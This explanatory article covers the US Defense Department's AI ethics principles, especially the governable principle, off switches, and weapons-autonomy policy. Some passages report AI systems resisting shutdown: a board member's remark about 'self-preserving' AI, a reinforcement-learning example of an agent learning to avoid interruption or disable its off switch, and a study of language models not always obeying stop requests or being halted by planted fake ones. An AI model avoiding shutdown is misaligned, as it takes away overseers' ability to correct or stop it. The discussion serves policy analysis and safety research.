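# The US Defense Department's AI ethics principles and the governability requirement

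## Where the five principles came from and what they say

The US Department of Defense, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, has five ethical principles for its use of artificial intelligence (AI): responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a Department press release of 24 February 2020, made them official and applied them to both combat and non-combat functions. They cover software that picks out targets in drone video, predicts when an engine will need repair or helps to choose officers for promotion. They apply only to the Department's own AI.

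Most of the principles' wording came from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee of technologists, executives and scholars that advises the Department but cannot bind it. The Board proposed its version in October 2019. The Department kept the five names but rewrote the sentences beneath them, in some places changing what it commits to.

### Project Maven and the request to the Board

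In April 2017 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Bob Work, set up a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the narrow first task of supplying algorithms to detect and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. Analysts could not keep up with the footage, which ran to millions of hours. According to a Department of Defense article on the project, the immediate focus was 38 classes of object.

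In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work with the Department on Maven. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that a protest letter had more than 3,100 signatures and that the software could help improve the targeting of drone strikes. The total reached about 4,000, according to Klare (2019) in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. Defence officials insisted that the AI would only lighten the analysts' workload. According to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), they also conceded that the ultimate aim was to help the military do its job better, which sometimes means finding and killing people. Some employees resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised never to develop AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025 and has since agreed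 to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

In 2018, long before that reversal, the Department had a problem with suppliers. In Klare's account, its leaders knew they would depend on Silicon Valley for talent, feared more resistance of the kind they had met at Google, and commissioned the study to show that they took ethics seriously. Josh Marcuse, the Board's executive director, told Defense One that the demand had come from inside the Department, particularly from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy. The two accounts are compatible, and Marcuse also hoped that published principles would calm suspicion in Silicon Valley. There was also a gap in policy, because the Department had had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012 but nothing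 comparable for the many other military uses of AI.

A defence official announced the request at a public Board meeting in Mountain View, California, on 11 July 2018, as C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018) reported. The Board's chairman was Eric Schmidt, formerly chairman of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

### The Board's study

The work took 15 months. The main report, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* of October 2019, describes three expert roundtables, two public listening sessions, advice from more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. A third listening session, planned for Harvard in January 2019, did not take place because a federal government shutdown kept the Board from publishing the legally required notice.

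The Board's guests included Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, and people from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Board said that they did not necessarily endorse the result. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials also "cross-examined" the draft, and the Board adjusted it to avoid compromising military effectiveness. The Board then tested the draft in a classified red-team session, in which participants look for a plan's weak points, and a table-top exercise, in which they talk through realistic scenarios. For both, it used current intelligence about how armed forces might use AI.

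The Defense Innovation Board started with 25 draft principles, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. It voted on the remaining five at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019, and its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that they passed with all in favour.

### What the Board took as given

The Board firmly distinguished AI from autonomy. It used the term AI to mean a range of information-processing techniques that serve some goal, from older expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, to machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. Autonomy concerns how much a machine does without human intervention. The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and this definition does not require AI.

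The Defense Innovation Board's longer supporting document, also titled *AI Principles*, gives examples of autonomous weapons without AI and of AI systems that aren't weapons. Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two anti-radar drones that the Air Force cancelled in the 1980s, would have counted as autonomous weapons but had no AI. The Navy's Sea Hunter, a submarine-hunting vessel, can carry AI but is unarmed. The principles therefore apply to a great deal of software that isn't used in weapons, but not to autonomous weapons that run without AI.

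The Board also started from the position that the law of war, the body of international law on armed conflict, already applies to AI. The foundations of that law are military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction between combatants and civilians, and honour. It places duties on people rather than weapons, so a commander who uses an autonomous weapon must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the Department adds AI to a weapon, its lawyers must still check that the weapon is not inherently indiscriminate or calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. Commanders may lawfully use software to inform their decisions, just as they may use aerial reconnaissance.

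Board members explained in the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) that they meant the principles to address only new questions that the existing framework might not cover. They also wrote in the main report that they did not intend to "restrict the Department's capabilities". Accordingly, none of the five principles prohibits any particular use of AI, and a prohibition has to come from law or another policy. Some commenters during the study wanted a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. The Board acknowledged them in a footnote and referred readers to its appendix on the law of war.

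The principles had more to add outside combat. The Board observed that the Department's existing ethics framework covered weapons and lethal force, but that logistics, personnel and office work had no formal equivalent, and staff there had only the general values of the armed services to guide them.

The Department replaced the Board's "should" with "will" throughout the adopted text, which turned advice into a commitment. Its other changes differ from principle to principle.

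### Responsible

The Board held that people must be responsible for AI systems because the systems are tools with no legal or moral agency. It divided this responsibility into three layers. First, the people who set a system's requirements, design it, buy it and test it are responsible for that work. Second, commanders and operators are responsible for how they use it during hostilities. Third, after hostilities, military justice deals with individual violations, and the United States as a state answers for breaches of international law.

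The Board gives the example of a commander who orders an operator to use an AI system. It wanted the commander's decision to be voluntary, intentional and informed, conditions it borrowed from philosophical theories of consent. The last condition is the most demanding, since someone must have trained the commander and explained how the system behaves. This matters because a person who cannot know what a machine is likely to do is poorly placed to take responsibility for it.

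Both versions call for "appropriate" levels of judgment, a term taken from the 2012 directive. US diplomats had defended the term in 2016, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon because the right level depends on what the weapon does, how close civilians are, and many other factors. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had attended one of the Board's roundtables, objected in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that the word "is open to a lot of interpretations". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Department's coordinating office for AI, said the wording was deliberately broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers.

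In the Board's version, human beings remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems, but the Department deleted "outcomes". Suppose a well-tested recognition tool, used as its operators had learned to use it, still contributes to a strike on the wrong building. The Board's wording would have made somebody responsible for that result, whereas an inquiry under the adopted wording could end after finding that everyone had developed, deployed and used the tool properly. The law of war would still govern the strike, so the deletion weakens the principle but not necessarily accountability as a whole.

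The Department also replaced "human beings" with "DoD personnel", which makes it less clear that a contractor's engineers are included. But it made the principle stricter by adding the word "care", so an official who exercised judgment negligently would not satisfy the 2020 text.

### Equitable

The equitable principle is about unintended bias. The Board explained that it avoided "fairness", the term AI researchers usually use, because the Department has a saying that fights should not be fair. The armed forces seek an unfair advantage over any adversary, partly to deter anyone from starting a war with them. The Board expected the principle to matter more outside combat than in it, because the Department already intends to harm its adversaries where law and ethics allow.

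Its main example is civilian. Idaho used an automated formula to allocate benefits to adults with developmental disabilities, and in 2016 a judge ruled that the scheme arbitrarily deprived people of their property. The formula, which the state had kept from recipients, relied on flawed data and contained statistical errors. The Board was not certain that the formula qualified as AI, but it saw the same danger in any military system that learns from old personnel records whom to promote. It wanted service members to be able to dispute such a system's conclusions about them.

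The Board added that "not all bias is bad". Bias in this sense means giving some factors more weight than others, which designers often do on purpose. The Board wanted targeting systems to be "appropriately biased" towards finding enemy combatants and sparing civilians. It objected to bias that nobody had chosen and that hurt people.

The Department changed "avoid" unintended bias in the 2019 text to "minimize" in the 2020 text. An auditor who finds unintended bias in a promotion tool has found a failure under "avoid", but under "minimize" must also ask how much bias remains and whether the Department could reasonably have removed more. "Minimize" is perhaps more realistic, since the Board itself held that every system has some bias built into it. The Department also removed the Board's qualification that the bias must be of a kind to "inadvertently cause harm to persons", which makes the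 adopted text broader in this respect. The principle now covers a maintenance model that neglects one type of aircraft because its records were patchy, even if nobody gets hurt.

### Traceable

A system is traceable if people can find out how its makers built it, what data went into it and how it works in operation. The Board pointed to "datasheets for datasets", a practice from AI research in which the people who assemble a dataset record how they collected and labelled it, what they assumed, and which uses it suits. An officer who later wants to use the data for something else can then check whether it is suitable. For systems already in the field, the Board suggested logging who used them and why, and regularly testing them with hypothetical cases to find hidden bias or brittleness.

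The Board wrote that "technical experts" should possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, and the Department changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel". This could extend the requirement to people who are not technical experts, such as operators, commanders and military lawyers. It could also reduce what anyone has to know, because the Department decides who is relevant and how much understanding is appropriate for them. The Board's version was about the Department's AI engineering discipline as a whole, whereas the adopted principle applies to how the Department develops and deploys its AI capabilities, which gives an auditor something more definite to examine.

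Neither version of the principle settles how to balance documentation against speed. Documentation takes time, and the same Board had recently urged the Department to treat speed as a measure of success in software development. Morgan Dwyer, a defence policy analyst, raised this conflict in CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, asking how the Department could keep its systems traceable without burdening fast-moving software teams with paperwork, and who would have the authority to settle such trade-offs.

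### Reliable

Reliability means that a system works safely within stated limits and that people keep testing it from development until retirement. The Department has long experience in testing complex machinery, and the Board held up the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, with more than 6,900 reactor-years of safe operation, as the standard to match. Machine learning makes testing harder. The Board gave the example of a decision aid that constantly receives new data. Testers may be unable to verify that data and may have no known right answer to compare with the output. The Board considered traditional test methods insufficient for systems that keep learning in use.

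The Board had asked for tests of "safety, security, and robustness", and the Department changed "robustness" to "effectiveness". A robust system keeps working when its inputs are strange or an enemy has tampered with them, while an effective system does its intended job. An image classifier can be effective without being robust. It may score very well on ordinary pictures and still mistake a turtle for a rifle, a kind of error that the Board said no small child would make. Testers following the 2020 wording have to show that the classifier does its job, but whether they must also try to fool it depends on how broadly they read "safety" and "security".

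The Department also shortened an explicit "domain of use" to explicit "uses". A domain covers conditions as well as tasks, so a system tested for spotting vehicles in open desert would need new tests before it was used over a city. Someone who reads "uses" to mean only tasks could count both as vehicle detection and skip the new tests.

### Governable, and the twelve recommendations

Under the fifth principle, governable, the Department commits to building AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to keeping the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

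The Board attached 12 recommendations to its main report, which it meant to be useful whatever wording the Department finally chose. The first was to formalise the principles through official policy so that they would last. Michael McQuade, the Board member who presented the report, also put this first when he listed the four most important recommendations, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. The Board also wanted a steering committee, reporting to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, to check that AI projects were consistent with the principles. It asked for better methods of testing and evaluation, with new infrastructure where the existing infrastructure was inadequate. It also proposed that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sort the Department's uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risk, so that mature technology could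 move quickly into low-risk work while riskier or less proven applications received closer scrutiny.

The other eight dealt mostly with skills and research: an engineering discipline for AI, training at every rank, reliability benchmarks, research on reproducing AI results and on how AI might affect deterrence and escalation, a university research programme, a yearly conference, and a Center review of how well the Department was applying the principles. When the Department adopted the five principles in February 2020, it made the Center the focal point for putting them into practice.

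## Governability: detecting unintended behaviour and stopping the system

The governable principle had three wordings in under four months. The Board amended its draft on the day of the vote, and the Department rewrote the amended version before adopting it. Klare records the draft wording.

| Version | What the system must detect and avoid | Who or what stops it | What calls for a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
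| Draft, October 2019 | Unintended harm and disruption | Unspecified | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Passed by the Board, October 2019 | Unintended harm or disruption | "human or automated" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Adopted, February 2020 | Unintended consequences | Unspecified | "unintended behavior" |

### The argument over the off switch

Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the Board, thought the draft needed an explicit statement that a human could reliably deactivate any of the Department's AI systems (Defense Daily, 2019). According to Federal News Network, he said that AI systems he had worked with had found "very tricky ways around the rules" and that some of their behaviour was "kind of self-preserving".

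Eric Schmidt, the chairman, proposed a compromise under which either a person or an automatic mechanism could deactivate the system, and the members accepted it. The disagreement seems to have been about speed. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* pointed out that if a human must always be able to step in, the system has to run slowly enough to allow it, which would often defeat its purpose. McQuade told reporters afterwards that whether a machine or a person deactivated the system probably mattered less than making sure it was deactivated. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, Hillis had dialled in and technical difficulties made the discussion hard to conduct. That may be why VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* reported that members had agreed on "human disengagement" and did not mention automatic disengagement.

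Because the Board's text reads "human or automated", a system with an automatic cut-off and no button for a person would satisfy it. Hillis therefore lost his main point in October, not in February. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) listed the removal of "human or automated" among changes that could prove contentious. Shanahan attributed most of the rewording to lawyers and maintained that it kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's version. He was largely right about this phrase, since the principle permits the same designs without it, but the Department did remove the principle's only mention of people.

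The loss of "escalatory" is harder to dismiss, although the word was logically redundant because the Defense Innovation Board's text also covered "other behavior". The Board was worried about a military version of a "flash crash", in which automated trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. Two opposing forces' AI systems could similarly drive each other towards a wider fight, with each system responding exactly as its designers intended. It is debatable whether that counts as "unintended behavior", and the original word at least gave testers a reason to look for it.

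### Weapons that nobody can call back

The Board explained in footnote 85 of its supporting document why it had not demanded that people be able to disable every AI system completely. The Department already has non-AI weapons that it cannot turn off or recall after a certain point, and the Board wrote that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". It conceded in the same footnote that worries about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and offered its wording as a way to accommodate both concerns.

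Many American weapons already select their own aimpoints, as Niewood told the Board in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles* (2019). Some air-to-air missiles find a target only when their seeker switches on in flight, and torpedoes search for theirs. If engineers replaced the software in such a missile's seeker with a trained image classifier and changed nothing else, it is hard to see why the new missile should need a recall link that the old one did without, especially as the enemy could try to jam the link.

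People tolerate a missile without a recall link for reasons that don't apply to every AI system. A missile flies for a short time, carries one warhead and searches a limited area, and it should behave in flight much as it did in tests. The commander can therefore decide nearly everything at launch. A system that keeps learning may change after its tests, and it may also run for months or in thousands of copies. Hillis objected that designers struggle to predict what such systems will do. Being able to stop a system later matters more when the commander can foresee less at the start.

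The argument in footnote 85 is reasonable for a short-range missile with fixed software but weak for AI systems in general. A better rule would make the required off switch depend on how long a system runs, how much damage it can do and how predictable it is, whether or not it contains AI. The Board proposed sorting AI uses by risk but did not include this in the principle. The adopted text also has no exception for weapons that can no longer be recalled, although the footnote suggests that the Board expected one in practice.

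### What detecting and avoiding require

Detecting, avoiding, disengaging and deactivating are four separate abilities, and an AI system can have some of them and lack others.

To detect unintended behaviour, people need a description of what could go wrong. The Defense Innovation Board assumed that AI systems will fail, sometimes "in surprising ways", and asked for a catalogue of possible failures that records the type of each and how much harm it could cause. Its examples include manipulation by an enemy, influences that the designers left out of their model, a system's ability to modify itself, and failures that arise when people and machines work together. The Board wanted both designers and users to have the catalogue, since a user is often the first to see something odd.

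The system also has to monitor itself while it runs. The hardest part is detecting when it has left its domain of use. An image classifier trained on desert scenes will still classify snowy scenes, and may do so with high confidence. Designers therefore need an additional measure of how far new images differ from the training images. The Board called for more research on this kind of detection, though it considered it less important for mature, low-risk applications.

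To avoid harm, the system has to act on a warning in time. The Board said the system could either ask a human operator for guidance or halt. Asking is useful only if an operator is available and can answer soon enough. Halting is quicker, but the cases below show that it is not always safe.

Other precautions limit the damage even when detection fails. According to Brookings, the Board suggested military equivalents of the circuit breakers that suspend trading on stock exchanges, such as limits on the force a system may use, separation between AI cyber systems, and layers of authorisation for some operations.

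### What disengaging and deactivating require

Disengagement means stopping what a system is doing, or taking it off a task, though the system may keep running. Deactivation means switching it off. If an operator disengages a drone in flight from an attack, it can fly home, but if the operator deactivates its flight software, it falls.

Operators can disengage one part of a system only if engineers have built its parts to be separable. The Board recommended isolation, which keeps a fault in one component from spreading, and graceful failure, in which the rest of the system carries on at a reduced level. In Defense One's *The Pentagon's AI Ethics Draft Is Actually Pretty Good* (2019), Heather Roff, a researcher involved in the drafting, called governability a "failsafe" and said it included guarding against the side effects of shutting AI programs down. For example, if five planning tools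 depend on one supply forecast, switching off a faulty forecast leaves all five without data. Board member Milo Medin expected the most complex questions in cyber operations, where a system's scope is harder to limit and linked systems can have effects that are difficult to understand.

Operators need a way to deactivate a system that doesn't depend on the faulty software. According to Federal News Network, Medin told reporters that designers could add separate hardware or a dedicated processor to ensure that the software never does certain things. Such safeguards are already common in ordinary computing. They work best for prohibitions that an engineer can state exactly, such as never firing outside a fixed arc, and are much less useful against behaviour that nobody anticipated.

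A person who can switch a system off also needs the authority to do so and enough evidence to know when. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that stopping depends on institutional practice as well as technology. He used two language models to classify incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly technical in cases of physical harm, and mostly legal or institutional in cases of informational, economic or societal harm. If military systems follow the same pattern, weapons mainly need better engineering, while a faulty promotion tool mainly needs an official with clear power to suspend it.

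### Safe interruptibility

Even a well-built off switch may fail if the system has learned to avoid it. For this point, the Board's supporting document relied on a 2016 result by Orseau and Armstrong in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which software (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because its designers want it to prefer the outdoor work. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going out falls to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. In other settings, the same incentive to avoid being shut down could lead an agent to disable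 its off switch.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change imposed on the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task it is learning. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns.

Orseau and Armstrong examined two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, which keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available in the next situation. Sarsa moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. If a person forces the agent to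 stop, that forced action enters Sarsa's estimate and distorts it. Q-learning's estimate uses the best available action instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes so after a simple modification.

The conditions are demanding for a military system. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite environment in which the agent can always get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often. To allow this, the probability that pressing the button interrupts the agent must start below one and rise towards one as learning goes on. An unreliable button is acceptable for a simulated robot but not for an armed one, so a military developer would have to finish this stage of training before deployment. The theorem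 also assumes that the designers have specified the right reward.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described interruptibility as one piece of corrigibility, the broader property of an AI system that helps its operators correct or replace it. The Board took the result as encouraging and noted later work that extended it to several agents. Today's AI agents mostly run on language models, which these proofs do not cover. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven current models obeyed most requests to stop, but none complied in every scenario.

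### How governability differs from reliability and human judgment

Reliability concerns whether a system does its job within its domain of use, while governability concerns what happens when it doesn't. A missile may hit its target in every test and still be impossible to stop, and an error-prone scheduling program may be easy to switch off. Good testing reduces how often anyone needs to stop a system, but people still need a way to stop it if some failures are unexpected.

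Human judgment over the use of force is another separate matter, which concerns the decision to attack and falls under the responsible principle. An officer may approve every strike but have no means of stopping a weapon after launch, while a weapon that chooses its own targets could have an excellent automatic cut-off. Schmidt told the meeting that systems should not cross the line of "human control, human responsibility", but the compromise he proposed on the off switch doesn't guarantee human control.

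### Five hard cases

The first case is a missile that its crew cannot recall and whose seeker has locked on to a fishing boat instead of a warship. The missile meets the adopted wording only if it can abort by itself, for instance by diverting into the sea when the image no longer matches its target. The Board's "human or automated" wording would clearly allow such a mechanism. Without one, the missile fails the principle as written, and the Department has to rely on the argument in footnote 85 and on careful limits set before launch.

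A defensive gun or missile system can leave an operator too little time to decide whether to fire. In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 15 seconds before impact. The defensive system takes 2 seconds to identify the missile and aim, and its interceptor needs 5 seconds to reach it, so the system must fire within 10 seconds of detection. The operator sees the identification at 2 seconds, then needs 3 seconds to take it in, 5 to judge whether it is right and 1 to press a button. The operator therefore presses the button 11 seconds after detection, which is one second too late.

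The designers therefore let the system fire as soon as it is ready, at 2 seconds. Suppose the "missile" is actually a friendly helicopter at a similar distance. The interceptor hits it at 7 seconds, before the operator presses the stop button at 11. An automatic check for the helicopter's identification signal might take half a second, which would delay firing to 2.5 seconds and still leave plenty of time against a real missile. The check would save the helicopter unless its transmitter had broken. With a better radar that gave 20 seconds' warning, the firing deadline would move to 15 seconds and the operator could approve each shot. The case for leaving people out therefore depends partly on the equipment, and a buyer who wants human control can sometimes get it through earlier detection. Otherwise, the operator's useful decision is when to turn on the automatic mode.

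A drone that loses its radio link may still behave as intended, but its operator can no longer stop it if that changes. In a submission to the Board, the Arms Control Association called for autonomous systems to deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators, according to Klare. Deactivating an armed drone in flight could make it crash into a village. Automatic disengagement is more sensible because the drone loses its permission to attack after a set time without contact but can still navigate and land. However, an enemy could then end the mission by jamming the radio, so commanders will be tempted to let the drone continue. The adopted wording doesn't forbid that, because losing contact is not in itself unintended behaviour.

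An enemy might also trigger the off switch directly. If a drone fleet obeys any correctly phrased stop command, its own side can control it easily, but an enemy can also easily ground it. Orseau and Armstrong noted that an agent should be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify. They gave a digitally signed message, which the receiver can check against a key, as one possible signal. Biyani and colleagues found that, without such a check, the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests to stop were also the easiest to halt with fake requests planted in their data. But any check can also fail when a legitimate operator needs to stop the system quickly. Perez uses an escalator for comparison, since anybody may press its stop button because doing so is generally safe. On a battlefield, a false stop can leave troops undefended, so the Department has to restrict who can stop the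 system and decide how many people to authorize.

The definition is hardest to apply when the system works as designed. For example, a decision-support system, which recommends targets for a person to approve, might list a building as an enemy barracks based on a three-year-old record, when the building is now a clinic. The software retrieves and ranks the record as its designers intended, and an officer approves the strike. The second half of the principle does not apply because the system has shown no "unintended behavior". Switching off the software would not stop the strike either, because a person ordered it.

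The first half of the adopted text does apply, since destroying a clinic is plainly an unintended consequence. To detect it in advance, however, the system would need to check the age of each record, compare the record with newer sources, and withhold a recommendation when the record is too old or the sources conflict. Designers could do this by including the age of the data in the domain of use, so that a three-year-old record falls outside it. Otherwise the officer may have no reason to doubt the recommendation. The Defense Innovation Board observed in its main report that commanders are judged under the law of war on the information available to them at the time. A strike on the clinic could therefore be an honest mistake in law, even if a better-designed system would have prevented it.

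## How the principles were turned into military policy

The five principles took effect in 2020 through a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense. The memorandum binds everyone in the Department, but nobody outside can enforce it and a later Secretary can withdraw it. It left most of the practical work unassigned. Over the next three years the Department assigned that work, wrote guidance for engineers and added the principles to its directive on autonomous weapons.

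### Plans, worksheets and a toolkit

The Department of Defense (2021) memorandum *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed on 26 May 2021, reaffirmed the principles for AI "of any scale", in combat and in office work. Hicks also set out six tenets for the programme that the Department calls Responsible AI:

- governance, meaning clear oversight within each part of the Department;
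- warfighter trust, which rests on training, testing and monitoring;
- risk management throughout the life of a product, including its purchase;
- requirements validation, which means writing Responsible AI into the formal statements of what a new system must do;
- cooperation with industry, universities and allies;
- a skilled workforce.

Of the six tenets, only the one on trust bears directly on governability. It calls for real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback, which all help people notice faults. None of the tenets mentions a way to stop a system. The tenet on requirements validation could have provided one, because a contractor has to build an off switch if the formal requirements include it, but Hicks did not specify what those requirements should contain.

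Her order was binding, but it mostly required planning. More than a dozen offices had 14 days to appoint a colonel or a civilian of equivalent rank to a working council, and the council had 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to finish an implementation plan. In March 2022, a commentary from RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, described the Department as still "wrestling with how to institutionalize" the idea. The plan came out that June, eight months late.

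In the meantime, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, had published more practical guidance. *Responsible AI Guidelines in Practice* (November 2021) gives companies and programme managers questions to answer as they plan, develop and deploy a system. They have to name the person accountable for it, consider whom it could harm, and work out in advance how to roll it back if it fails. For a supply forecasting system, that could mean keeping the old forecasting method available. The unit wrote the guidelines for its own projects, and they do not bind the rest of the Department.

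The council's plan was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. It groups proposed actions under Hicks's six tenets, as Edwards (2022) reported in *Pentagon Launches Strategy for Responsible AI Implementation*. Each of these 64 "lines of effort" has a lead office and an estimated timescale, but a line of effort does not stop a programme whose system cannot be switched off.

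Suppliers also had to deal with the Department's own vocabulary. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* recommended adapting "governable" to "safe", the nearest term in a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for civilian industry. The Department kept "governable", a term that at least makes control a requirement separate from safety.

In November 2023 the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which had absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the year before, released a Responsible AI Toolkit. This website guides a project team through an assessment, from first plans to continuous monitoring, and suggests software for the problems the team finds. Teams can look up methods for detecting changes in their input data, for example, but they are not required to use the toolkit.

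### Directive 3000.09

Weapons are subject to stricter rules under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which replaced the 2012 version on 25 January 2023. The directive binds every part of the Department and covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon, so separate software that recommends targets to an officer appears to fall outside it.

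The directive repeats all five principles in full and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them and with the Pathway, which gave the Pathway authority it had lacked. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that plans exist for meeting the principles. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman must verify that the AI will meet the principles in use.

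Many weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. They must still follow the directive's design rules. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, agreed that it did not "radically change" the old policy.

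The design rules are much more specific than the governable principle. A weapon must complete its engagements within limits on time, area and other factors that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Its controls must include clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate its functions. For weapons that go through senior review, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. Except for the limit on area, the rules on ending engagements and deactivating functions were already in the 2012 directive, so the Department did not derive them from the 2020 principle.

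Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a 10-kilometre square for 30 minutes. Testers can jam its radio and see whether it stops attacking when the time is up, as it must if it cannot reach an operator. If it passes 300 such trials in a row, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in those conditions, because a drone with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but gives no percentage, so officials still have to decide how many trials are enough. The principle is much harder to test because "unintended consequences" has no boundary comparable to 30 minutes or the edge of a square.

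The engagement rule is also narrower. If the drone bombs a clinic inside the square after 20 minutes, the strike is within its time and area limits. The directive would class it as an "unintended engagement", but only requires designers to reduce the risk of such engagements to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives.

A missile that locks on to a fishing boat may well satisfy the engagement rule even if it cannot be recalled, because its flight is short. But if its seeker uses AI, the missile must also be consistent with the governable principle. The directive contains both requirements but does not explain how to reconcile them.

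The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have a person ready to intervene. It defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it also permits other kinds of autonomous weapons. The requirement to be able to deactivate "functions" is also modest. A ship's crew might be able to switch off a launcher's automatic mode but not stop an interceptor already in flight.

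The directive also brings back robustness, which the 2020 principles had dropped, by requiring AI in weapons to be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing.

The 2023 text was still current in July 2026, although a rewrite was under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before then.

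The rewrite could change both what the directive covers and how strict it is. Vincent (2026) reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Department to ask how the new version would guard against risks from autonomous weapons and from the targeting recommendations of decision-support systems. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. CSIS proposed treating the whole "kill chain", the steps leading to a strike, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover software that recommended bombing a clinic based on an old record, even if an officer approved the strike.

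### Governability abroad

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021, and the British Ministry of Defence published five in its June 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and released a revised version that November. None of these three documents is a treaty.

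| Text | Unintended consequences | Stopping the system | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US principle, 2020 | AI must be able to detect and avoid them | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Unspecified |
| NATO, 2021 | AI must allow for detecting and avoiding them | Steps "such as" disengagement or deactivation | "Appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| UK, 2022 | Those responsible must mitigate unintended bias and harm | No separate requirement | Clearly defined means of human control |
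| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Detecting and avoiding them is one example of a safeguard | Disengaging or deactivating is one example of a response | Unspecified in this passage |

NATO's version is the closest to the American one. It requires the ability to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system behaves in unintended ways, which leaves room for milder responses, for instance restricting a drone to reconnaissance while engineers look for the fault. Unlike the American text, it also calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction".

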